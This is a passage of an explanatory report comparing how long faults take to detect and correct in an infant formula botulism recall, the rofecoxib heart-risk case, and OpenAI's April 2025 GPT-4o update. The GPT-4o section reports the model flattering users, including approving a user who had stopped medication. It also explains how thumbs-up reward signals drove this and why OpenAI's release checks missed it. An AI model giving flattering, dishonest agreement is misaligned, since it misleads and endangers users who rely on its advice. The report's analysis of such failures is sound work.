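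The FDA said in a warning letter, *Walmart, Inc* (2025), that the formula had remained on Walmart shelves in 21 states between 12 and 26 November. The agency had phoned Walmart about the problem on 18 November and followed up with six emails, but still had no evidence that the company had fixed it. Albertsons, Kroger and Target received similar letters. Target had told the FDA that it electronically blocked sales of the cans on the recall dates, yet a shop in New Hampshire sold one on 16 November, according to Make Food Safe's *Retailers Who Left ByHeart Formula on Store Shelves After Recall*, a law firm's blog post.

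American law forbids shops to sell adulterated food, so the FDA could threaten seizure or a court order. But a shop that doesn't have to register with the FDA as a food facility doesn't need a written recall plan, although the factory that supplies it does. Shops, the weakest part of the recall, therefore had the fewest duties to prepare for one.

### Tracing the milk powder

On 19 November, eight days after the full recall, the FDA began working backwards from the batch codes on sick babies' cans to find out where the bacterium came from. The FDA's *Clostridium botulinum/Infant Formula/Nov 2025* describes five batches that 12 of the babies had drunk. The number of possible sources can grow with each step back. ByHeart had made these batches from 14 lots of base mix and eight lots of whole milk powder, and the powder came from 33 lots of liquid milk.

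Laboratories then compared the DNA of bacteria from babies, cans and ingredients. Bacteria from a sick baby matched bacteria from unopened formula and from organic whole milk powder. The powder came from Organic West Milk, whose processor was Dairy Farmers of America. But the laboratories found 17 different strains in all, so a single contaminated delivery is an unlikely explanation. The FDA has not found the root cause.

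ByHeart already had to write a hazard analysis. In a March 2023 letter, republished by the food-safety lawyer Bill Marler, the FDA had named *C. botulinum* among the hazards that formula makers should consider. Ordinary pasteurisation doesn't kill the spores. If a factory has no other step that kills them, the safety of its formula depends on its suppliers.

The FDA also traced forwards from Organic West Milk to find which other formula makers used its milk. The supplier gave the FDA a customer list that omitted the manufacturers of Nara Organics, a formula brand with less than 1% of the market. The FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2026) reports that four babies who had drunk Nara developed botulism in April and May 2026. The agency contacted Nara on 12 June, and the company recalled its formula the next day.

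Bacteria from one of these four babies matched bacteria from the ByHeart outbreak. The FDA's *Post-Outbreak Response Activities* concludes that the two outbreaks had a common source of contamination, although the agency doesn't know where the milk became contaminated. The correction latency therefore depends on where the fault was. ByHeart recalled all of its formula within six days, but if the fault was in the milk supply, babies were still drinking a product made with that milk until at least 13 June 2026, 220 days after California's alert.

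With a complete customer list, the FDA could have tested Nara's formula months before anyone fell ill from it. That might still not have prevented the second outbreak, because the evidence against the milk was uncertain in late 2025.

### How quickly other recalls begin

The Inspector General's 2017 audit examined 30 of the 1,557 food recalls reported to the FDA between October 2012 and May 2015. Companies took a median of 29 days and a mean of 57 days to begin a recall after the FDA learned of a potential hazard, according to Food Safety News' *FDA chasing after voluntary recalls but doesn't often take mandatory route* (2018). A few very slow recalls raised the mean, and the slowest took more than 300 days, as Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS inspector general* notes. ByHeart began its recall within three days of California's alert.

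Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA commissioner, replied that voluntary recalls began, on average, within four calendar days of a problem's discovery (Daily Intake's *OIG Report Finds FDA Recall Process Is Slow*, 2018). Both figures could be accurate. The auditors chose their 30 cases by judgement, not at random, so they may have picked more troublesome ones, and they and the FDA may have counted from different events. The audit is good evidence that some recalls start very late, but it can't reliably establish how quickly a typical recall starts.

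A second audit, HHS OIG's *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process* (2024), examined the FDA's response to contamination at an Abbott formula factory in Michigan. Nestle (2024), a nutrition scholar, lists its main findings. The FDA took more than 15 months to address a whistleblower's complaint from February 2021. Staff didn't pass another, from October 2021, to senior officials. One inspection took place 102 days after a complaint. The agency never used its power to require a formula recall.

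Abbott had found *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill newborns, in three tests of formula that it hadn't distributed. The FDA learned of these results only during later inspections, according to *FDA's Failures in the Infant Formula Debacle Cry Out for Reform*, from the advocacy group ACSH. The duty to notify covers only formula that has left the manufacturer's control, so a manufacturer can find a serious hygiene problem and not report it if it holds the batch back. The auditors urged the FDA to keep asking Congress for stronger notification powers, Just Food reported.

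### Surveillance and tracing in 2026

In July 2025 the CDC scaled back FoodNet, its network for actively tracking foodborne infections in ten states. It cut the number of germs the states must track from eight to two, *Salmonella* and the group of *E. coli* that includes O157:H7. Tracking is now optional for the other six, including *Listeria*, which caused the Boar's Head outbreak. The change didn't delay the discovery of the ByHeart outbreak, because FoodNet never covered infant botulism. Health officials can still find outbreaks of those six germs through ordinary case reports and DNA matching. The main loss is that, without steady counts from the same places, it is harder to tell whether an illness has become more common or whether a safety rule has worked.

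In March 2025 the health department also announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it said that inspectors would keep theirs. The FDA (2026) told consumer groups in January 2026 that hiring for formula inspections remained a priority.

Better tracing will take longer. In 2022 the FDA finalized a rule that requires companies handling certain foods to record each batch's movements in a standard form and provide the records within 24 hours of a request. Companies were supposed to comply by January 2026, but Congress has barred the FDA from enforcing the rule before 20 July 2028. Even then, it will apply mainly to fresh produce, seafood, eggs, nut butters and soft cheeses, and it will not cover milk powder or infant formula.

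## Finding a drug's side effects from reports: rofecoxib

Heart attacks are so common that a painkiller can cause tens of thousands of them without any single case looking odd. This probably happened with rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999 until it withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004. About 20 million Americans took it, according to *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004), the written testimony from a Senate Finance Committee hearing held seven weeks after the withdrawal. Infant botulism is much rarer, so three cases in newborns who had drunk the same brand of formula were enough to worry officials in California.

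Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 contributes to pain and swelling, while COX-1 helps the stomach work normally and helps blood clot. Blocking COX-1 can make the stomach bleed. Gurkirpal Singh, a rheumatologist at Stanford, told the senators that such bleeding killed an estimated 16,500 people a year. Rofecoxib blocks only COX-2, so it was expected to give the same pain relief with fewer bleeds.

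### What Merck and the FDA knew before approval

Merck's scientists were discussing the danger to the heart by November 1996. Older painkillers weakly prevent clots, so patients on rofecoxib might have more heart attacks than patients on those drugs, even if rofecoxib didn't harm the heart. By April 1998 the scientists also had evidence that drugs like rofecoxib reduce prostacyclin, which helps prevent unwanted clots, so the drug might itself cause heart attacks. A juice maker that knew this much about a hazard would have had to document how it controlled it, while drug regulators relied on the trials.

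In those trials, an FDA reviewer noticed 12 cardiovascular events among 1,631 patients on rofecoxib and one among 412 on placebo. The rate was three times as high on rofecoxib, but this is weak evidence, because if the 13 events had fallen at random among these patients, the placebo group would have had one or none about 23% of the time. The reviewer wrote that only a larger database could settle the question. The FDA approved the drug without waiting for one. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* gives the approval date as 20 May 1999.

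The trials also left out many of the people most at risk. Merck excluded patients taking aspirin from many trials, and people take aspirin mainly to prevent heart disease. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, cited a later study in which 42% of rofecoxib users had a history of major cardiovascular disease.

### The VIGOR trial and the argument about naproxen

Merck had started a larger trial, VIGOR, in January 1999. Researchers randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to a high dose of rofecoxib or to naproxen and followed them for eight months on average. They wanted to compare stomach problems, and rofecoxib roughly halved them. But 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. By Psaty's calculation, 1,000 patients who took rofecoxib instead of naproxen for a year would have 24 fewer stomach events, about eight of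 them severe, and six more heart attacks.

The article, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, left out three of the 20 heart attacks. The journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, wrote in *Expression of Concern* (2005) that at least two of its authors had known about the three more than four months before publication. Merck replied that these heart attacks had happened after the study's cut-off date. Leaving them out lowered the ratio only from 5 to 4.25, so the article's description of the difference as a benefit of naproxen probably mattered more.

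VIGOR had no placebo group, because patients on placebo would have been in pain and left the study. The result could therefore mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. For that to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, and Merck's own scientists had estimated that aspirin prevented 25% to 30%. With only 24 heart attacks in the trial, the true ratio of the heart attack rate on rofecoxib to the rate on naproxen was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.68 to about 20. Even at 1.68, naproxen would have had to prevent 40% of heart attacks to explain the difference.

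Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, combined the observational studies of naproxen and found that it lowered the risk of a heart attack by about 14%. They also pooled the rofecoxib trials in the order their results became available. The results available by the end of 2000 showed that patients on rofecoxib had 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack, with little sign that the ratio depended on what the comparison patients had taken. They concluded that the drug should have come off the market several years earlier. The placebo-controlled trials alone were less conclusive. Their results as of December 2000 suggested roughly double the risk of death or a clotting event, but the confidence interval included no effect.

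The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000 and presented them to its advisers in February 2001. That September it told Merck that a press release claiming a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" was "simply incomprehensible". But the label didn't mention the heart attacks until 11 April 2002, and then only under "Precautions", a less prominent section than "Warnings". David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, testified that the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. Singh blamed the delay on the FDA's need to negotiate labels with companies. In 2007, Congress gave the agency power to order label changes and safety studies.

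### The evidence that settled it

A large trial designed to measure heart attacks could have settled the dispute. A trial with 30,000 patients was announced in November 2001 but never started. Singh quoted a slide for Merck's senior executives, reported by the *New York Times*, containing the words "no compelling marketing need for such a study".

The answer came from APPROVe, a trial in which Merck was testing whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps. In *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues report that 46 of the 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. Adjusted for time in the study, the rate on rofecoxib was 1.92 times the rate on placebo. Because the comparison group took a placebo, a protective effect of naproxen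 could not explain the difference. The safety board recommended stopping the trial. Merck contacted the FDA on 27 September 2004 and withdrew the drug three days later.

Sandra Kweder, who represented the FDA at the hearing, credited the finding to the agency's vigilance in requiring long-term trials. Singh called it "a lucky break for patients", because Merck had designed APPROVe to win approval for another use. Both accounts are partly right. The FDA had insisted that Merck's trials monitor heart problems carefully, but neither the FDA nor Merck had made sure that a trial designed to test whether the drug caused them took place.

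Graham had meanwhile spent nearly three years on a study with Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health insurer and hospital group. In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) compared the prescriptions of 8,143 patients who had suffered a heart attack or sudden cardiac death with those of similar patients who hadn't. The odds of such an event were 1.59 times as high on rofecoxib as on celecoxib, a rival drug of the same type, and 3.58 times as high at large doses. Naproxen gave no protection. Graham testified that in August 2004 his superiors pressed him to soften his conclusions. Kweder replied that colleagues had raised scientific objections and that Graham had revised the conclusions voluntarily.

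### Rofecoxib on the common timeline

| Event | Date | Rofecoxib |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 May 1999 | The FDA approves the drug |
| First harm | Unknown | Nobody can tell which patient's heart attack was the first that the drug caused |
| First report | June 2000 | Merck gives the FDA the VIGOR results |
| Problem recognised | February 2001 | An FDA reviewer concludes that patients had more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on naproxen |
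| Decision | 28 September 2004 | Merck tells the FDA that it will withdraw the drug |
| Fix live | 30 September 2004 | Merck withdraws it |
| Exposure ended | Unknown | Patients may still have had tablets at home |
| Public told | November 2000 to September 2004 | The VIGOR article, the new label and the withdrawal |

The date of recognition is debatable. February 2001 seems the fairest choice, because by then someone at an agency able to act had described the problem in writing. By that date, detection took about 20 months from release, and correction took at least 44. But Merck held that the evidence became convincing only with APPROVe. If recognition came in late September 2004, detection took more than five years and correction took a few days. The drug was on sale for 64 months either way, so a company that disputes the evidence for longer can appear to fix faults faster.

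### How many people rofecoxib harmed

Graham's Kaiser study led to an estimate of nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the US, which he considered very conservative. He told the Senate Finance Committee that the risks seen in VIGOR and APPROVe put the number between 88,000 and 139,000, and that 30% to 40% of these people had probably died. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, estimated up to 160,000 cases, including strokes.

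The low and high estimates come from different comparisons. The Kaiser study compared rofecoxib with celecoxib, so it would understate the danger if celecoxib also raised the risk. The trials had better comparison groups, but their patients, doses and lengths of treatment differed from those in ordinary practice.

*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) mentions a much larger figure, a potential 1.3 million extra cases worldwide. This is 80 million users multiplied by the 16 extra cases per 1,000 patients seen in APPROVe. Patients in that trial were followed for about two and a half years on average, while many of the 80 million must have taken the drug for only a few weeks, so the true number is probably far lower.

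### How a report reaches the regulator

Most of what regulators hear about side effects comes from spontaneous reports, which people send because they suspect a drug has caused harm rather than as part of a study. American doctors and patients can report voluntarily to the FDA's MedWatch programme or to the manufacturer.

Under section 314.80 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer has 15 calendar days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. Serious reactions include those that are life-threatening or cause death, hospitalization, disability or a birth defect. A reaction is unexpected if the drug's current label doesn't list it. Manufacturers report other reactions quarterly for the first three years after approval and annually after that.

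The company must submit a spontaneous report even if it doubts that the drug caused the reaction. This makes the duty easier to enforce than the one on formula makers, which applies only once a company has good reason to suspect its product. The drug rule is weaker for cases from a company's own post-approval studies, which need a 15-day report only if the company sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the reaction.

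The 15-day reporting period starts when the company learns of the case, so it doesn't start if a doctor treats a heart attack and never suspects the painkiller.

In Europe, companies have 15 days to report serious reactions and 90 days to report others. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs a shared database, EudraVigilance, which receives reports from companies and national regulators. EUPATI's *EudraVigilance*, a teaching page for patients, dates the first direct patient reporting to 2003, in Denmark and the Netherlands. New legislation extended direct patient reporting in 2012.

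On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. AEMS replaces FAERS, the older database of drug reports, and separate systems for other products. The FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year across seven databases. It now publishes reports as they arrive instead of quarterly, and it planned to include every product it regulates by the end of May. In July the FDA still said it "is implementing" the system.

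A better database doesn't help if companies send poor reports. Research described in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) found that, in the related reporting system for medical devices, the FDA had let some manufacturers send incomplete, inaccurate and late information, which led to an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events.

### The mathematics of a signal

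Nobody can spot a new pattern by reading millions of reports, so regulators check whether a reaction makes up a larger share of reports about one drug than of reports about all other drugs. Every report goes into one of four boxes. The numbers here are invented.

| | Reports of the reaction | Reports of anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 99,500 | 100,000 |

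The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the first share by the second:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (20 / 1,000) / (500 / 100,000) = 0.02 / 0.005 = 4

The reaction makes up 2% of reports about this drug and 0.5% of reports about the other drugs. If the drug were typical, about five of its 1,000 reports would mention the reaction, but 20 do.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

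ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (20 × 99,500) / (980 × 500) ≈ 4.06

The two ratios are close whenever the reaction makes up a small share of the reports.

A ratio of 4 could still arise by chance, so regulators also set minimum requirements. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, required at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from what we would expect if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more slightly less than one time in 20. The example passes easily, with a chi-squared value above 40. A study in the EMA's catalogue instead required at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval for the PRR entirely above 1. The interval in the example runs from about 2.6 to 6.2.

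Evans and colleagues tried their rule on 15 recently launched drugs in the UK's database and got 481 signals. About 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, and 13% were probably symptoms of the illness the drug was treating. The other 17% needed further investigation.

The ratio of observed to expected reports is unreliable when counts are very small. If a database contains one report of a reaction where we would expect 0.01, the ratio is 100, but it rests on one patient. Bayesian shrinkage starts from the assumption that most drugs are unrelated to most reactions, and moves away from it only as reports accumulate. A simple version adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number. The ratio for the single report then falls from 100 to 1.5 / 0.51, or about 2.9. The ratio for the 20 reports in the example falls much less, from 4 to 20.5 / 5.5, or about 3.7, because more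 reports support it.

The same mathematics works on complaints about chatbots, provided that someone has sorted them by product and by harm.

### Why a signal is neither a rate nor a proof

The table doesn't show how many people took the drug. If 10,000 people took it, 20 reports would mean that at least one in 500 had the reaction. If 10 million took it, the figure would be one in 500,000. The PRR is 4 in both cases. The PRR also depends on what else people report about the drug. If a painkiller gives many patients a rash, the rash reports will reduce the share of its reports that are about heart attacks, and the drug will look safer for the heart.

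Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. At that rate, 20 reports would represent about 330 cases. Under-reporting can distort the PRR when reporting rates differ between reactions or drugs. Doctors are less likely to report a reaction that doesn't surprise them, such as a heart attack in a 70-year-old with arthritis.

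Patients in the Kaiser study had about 3.5 heart attacks or sudden cardiac deaths per 1,000 people each year. A doctor with 100 such patients would see one roughly every three years. If a drug raised the risk by half, that would become one about every two years, and nobody would notice the difference. Psaty testified that reports to MedWatch are useful only for rare, serious reactions that are unrelated to the illness being treated.

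Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*, searched VigiBase, the World Health Organization's collection of reports from more than 100 countries. They found no report linking rofecoxib to an acute heart attack before the last quarter of 2003. The signal crossed their threshold in the last quarter of 2004, just after Merck had withdrawn the drug, and was strongest in 2006 and 2008, when the drug was no longer on sale. About 93% of the 2,422 heart attacks had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them afterwards. Patadia and colleagues suggest that publicity and lawsuits prompted many of these reports. They searched for only three narrow medical terms, which didn't include plain "myocardial infarction", so they may have missed some earlier reports.

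Late reports can also hide problems with other drugs, an effect known as masking. Suppose that, in the worked example, publicity about a different drug adds 2,000 reports of the same reaction. The count c rises from 500 to 2,500, and the reaction now makes up about 2.5% of reports about all other drugs. The PRR falls from 4 to about 0.8 and the signal disappears, although nothing about the first drug has changed. If analysts suspect masking, they can exclude the publicised drug's reports and recalculate the PRR.

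### Searching medical records

Active surveillance avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on anyone suspecting the drug. Analysts search insurance claims or medical records for everyone who took it, which gives them the number of users that spontaneous reports lack. They then compare the rate of heart attacks among those users with the rate among similar people who didn't take the drug.

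The FDA began building its own system, Sentinel, in 2008. By 2016 it included data on 178 million people, according to Patadia and colleagues. Insurers and health systems keep patients' records on their own computers in a common format. To answer a question, the FDA sends them a computer program, and they run it and return only summary results.

Patadia and colleagues tested how early such a network might have detected rofecoxib's heart attack risk, using health records covering 30 million people in four European countries. A signal appeared in the third quarter of 2000, four years before one appeared in VigiBase. At that point, patients had 4.5 times the rate of heart attacks while taking the drug. But the method didn't adjust for differences between people who took rofecoxib and people who didn't, and the ratio later fell to about 2, so some of the early signal may have been bias. Analysts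 would also have had to wait six months to a year for the data.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues ran a similar test on British records using two methods. First they compared patients who had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar rofecoxib users who hadn't. This showed a clear risk after three years. Then they compared the three months before each patient's event with earlier periods for the same patient, which cancels out lasting differences between patients, such as sex or a family history of heart disease. This showed a clear risk after two years, with the risk 3.9 times as high.

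The second method is weaker for new drugs because, when a drug's use is growing quickly, any patient is more likely to be taking it this month than a year ago, whether or not it does harm. This may partly explain why the estimate over all five years was only 1.8. Two years also isn't fast for rofecoxib, because the FDA already had the VIGOR results 13 months after approval. Records would have helped mainly by answering the objection about naproxen.

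### How long drug problems take to surface

Rofecoxib's five years on the market were not unusual for a drug with a serious safety problem. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them (32%), the agency later added its most prominent kind of warning or issued a safety communication, or the drug left the market for safety reasons. Only three were withdrawn. The first safety event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. That includes both the time taken to find a problem and the time taken to act on it, which the study can't separate.

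The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* lists the possible problems, or signals, that its staff find in reports. In *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, Dhodapkar, Shi and colleagues (2022) counted 603 signals listed between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them, and 78% of those had led to action, nearly always a change to the drug's label. This is a much better yield than Evans and colleagues got, but the FDA lists a signal only after its staff decide it deserves attention.

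Dhodapkar and colleagues also checked whether other evidence supported the FDA's decisions on signals from 2014 and 2015. When they found relevant published studies on a resolved signal, those studies supported regulatory action in about 30% of cases. Sentinel had examined only four of the resolved signals, and none of its assessments supported the action taken. Some of the warnings added to labels may therefore describe reactions that the drugs don't cause. An unnecessary warning does far less harm than withdrawing a useful drug, so it makes sense for the FDA to require less evidence to add one. With rofecoxib, though, the agency took 22 months to change the label.

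## A chatbot update withdrawn: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. Some users soon posted alarming replies they had received, several of which appear in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). ChatGPT had praised a business idea for selling "shit on a stick". When a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user said that within an hour it insisted they were a messenger from God.

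These replies are sycophantic, meaning the model flatters people or agrees with them at the expense of honesty. OpenAI withdrew the update within about five days and published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May and describes how the company trains and checks its updates. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog post of the same title, had found the first explanation "relatively thin" but likened the second to a good report on a computer outage, though it is still a company's account of its own mistake.

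### How the update went wrong

A ChatGPT model starts as a base model, which has learned from a huge amount of text but isn't yet good at conversation. OpenAI fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers, some written by people and some by existing models. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, OpenAI's system scores the answer, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely.

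The score combines several reward signals. They can measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec's instruction not to be sycophantic has an effect in this kind of training only if the reward signals reflect it and carry enough weight.

For the April update, OpenAI added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also like being agreed with. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 study by Anthropic, a rival AI company, in which models of human preferences often rated well-written flattery above accurate answers that contradicted the user.

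The update also included changes to the model's use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI tests such changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example of how this can happen, a user asks whether to put all their savings into a bad business idea, and the model can give a frank or a flattering answer. Change A adds 0.12 to the frank answer's score and 0.36 to the flattering answer's. Change B adds 0.16 and 0.32, respectively.

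| Reward signals in use | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 | Frank |
| Main signal and change A | 0.92 | 0.86 | Frank |
| Main signal and change B | 0.96 | 0.82 | Frank |
| Main signal and both changes | 1.08 | 1.18 | Flattering |

A company that tested changes A and B separately would see the frank answer win both times. Together, the two changes outweigh the main signal, although neither alters it.

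Factors other than reward signals may also have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update had also launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour. OpenAI found that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### The checks before release

OpenAI evaluated the combined model before releasing it, starting with offline evaluations, in which the model answers fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. The results generally looked good.

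Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

The safety evaluations came next, and these can block a release. They mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to help with something harmful, though OpenAI also checked the model's answers on suicide and health. Sycophancy often puts the user at risk, and that user may have no bad intentions. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. For its most advanced models and risky new kinds of product, OpenAI also tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and has people try to break the safeguards.

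The last check was an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model and the company compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

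A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped, because this fault, unlike a drug's rare side effects, was common enough for a small group to encounter. But people who received flattering answers could see them as an improvement. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of ratings to judge it, so the test was likely to miss the same problems as the training. A juice plant avoids this by checking its temperature recorder against a separate thermometer.

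OpenAI had good results from users and a vague warning from some of its testers. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. It would be impractical to cancel every release that somebody finds slightly off, but OpenAI could have spent a few more days finding out what the testers had noticed.

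Georgetown Law also cites a *Financial Times* report, published two weeks before the update, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The cuts may have made the company less willing to wait, but they don't explain why the tests missed the fault. The tests didn't measure sycophancy, so spending more time on them probably wouldn't have revealed it.

### What OpenAI knew before the release

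OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a hazard. Its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company had written in its Model Spec that models should avoid it. OpenAI also knew which tests it ran before a release, so it could have noticed that none of them covered sycophancy.

OpenAI apparently didn't know that these particular changes would combine so badly. It also said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier and hadn't made a primary focus. That lesson concerns the risk more than the hazard, because a model's habit of excessive praise is merely annoying when someone shares a bad poem but dangerous when someone asks whether to stop taking a medicine.

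### Five days on the common timeline

| Event | Date in 2025 | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 24 to 25 April | OpenAI rolls out the update over two days |
| First harm | Unknown | Nobody has established who was harmed first |
| First report | By 27 April | Users' feedback reaches OpenAI |
| Problem recognised | 27 April | OpenAI sees that the model isn't behaving as intended |
| Decision | 27 and 28 April | OpenAI chooses to change the system prompt, then to roll back |
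| Fix live | Late on 27 April, then about 29 April | A new system prompt reduces the problem, and the previous version replaces the update |
| Exposure ended | About 29 April | The rollback finishes after around 24 hours |
| Public told | Week of 28 April | OpenAI publishes its first explanation |

Detection took three days from the start of the release, and correction took about two more. Detection took 682 days for ByHeart's formula and about 20 months for rofecoxib, where correction took at least another 44 months.

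OpenAI changed the system prompt within hours of recognising the problem, and this partial fix reduced much of the harm. Rolling back the update was a more complete fix, but it took longer because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Unlike in a food recall, OpenAI had no stock to find in shops, and no regulator had to classify the withdrawal.

The fault was also unusually easy to see, because users can read a chatbot's replies and post them online the same day, whereas nothing about a heart attack shows that a painkiller caused it. Georgetown Law reports that experts have warned that models may become sycophantic in subtler ways that are harder to detect. So the three days are a poor guide to how quickly OpenAI would notice a model that agreed with people only slightly too often.

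Even three days may be too low, because exposure began before 24 April for people in the A/B test. Some testers had also noticed that something was wrong before the release, much as inspectors at the Boar's Head plant recorded mould long before the outbreak. If the testers' unease counts as recognition of the fault, OpenAI detected it before the release and took longer to correct it than the table shows.

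The update also reached many people in those five days, as OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. To take an invented rate, if one in 100,000 of them had received a reply that led to a dangerous decision, that would be 5,000 people.

A rollback doesn't undo advice that people already received. Someone who stopped taking medication on 26 April because ChatGPT approved would not have learned from the rollback that the approval came from a faulty model. After a food recall, the company and health officials try to reach people who already bought the product. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had informed the users who received such replies. The two blog posts were public, but users would have had to come across them and connect them with their own conversations.

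### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI set out most of its changes in the post of 2 May.

| Practice in April 2025 | Promise |
|---|---|
| No release test for sycophancy | Add sycophancy tests to the release process |
| Problems such as hallucination, deception and personality didn't normally block a launch | Let them block one, even if the evidence is only testers' judgement and the A/B results look good |
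| User metrics outweighed testers' doubts | Give spot checks more weight in the final decision |
| Small A/B test before release | In some cases, also let volunteers try the model and comment on it first |
| No announcement, because OpenAI expected a subtle update | Announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations |

In its first post, OpenAI had also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback, and to let people choose from several default personalities.

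The second promise in the table would have mattered most in April, because it would have let the testers stop the update without proving what was wrong. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, since they can see whether OpenAI announces an update but don't normally hear about a launch it has blocked. At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes, without technical details, and hadn't arranged independent verification. A food factory has to show an inspector its records, but OpenAI had made these promises only in blog posts.

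Georgetown Law also quotes Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, who said that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. A rollback can't make those changes, and this one returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o that had its own faults.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

By late August 2025, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*, some users complained that GPT-5 was inaccurate and lacked the warm, friendly personality they were used to. OpenAI then let paying subscribers go back to GPT-4o.

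OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told *The Verge* that the company knew of people who "actually felt like they had a relationship with ChatGPT", and that it believed less than 1% of users had an unhealthy one. OpenAI claimed 700 million weekly users that month, so 1% would be 7 million people.

The April rollback removed a version only a few days old, so few people can have grown attached to it, though GPT-4o itself had been in ChatGPT much longer. Patients who lost rofecoxib lost a painkiller that was easier on the stomach, but they could try another drug for the same pain. Someone who regards a chatbot as a friend may not accept a different model as a replacement.

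Sycophancy is harder to correct than most faults because the agreeable manner that can harm some people is also part of what others like, and those most attached to it may be the most upset when it goes. Complaints don't show how many people suffered real distress, and some people objected only because they found GPT-5 less accurate. Still, a company that plans to remove a model can prepare for such distress, for example by giving notice and keeping the old version available for a while. OpenAI offered the old version to people who paid, but whether people paid has little to do with whether they needed it or could use it safely.

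### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

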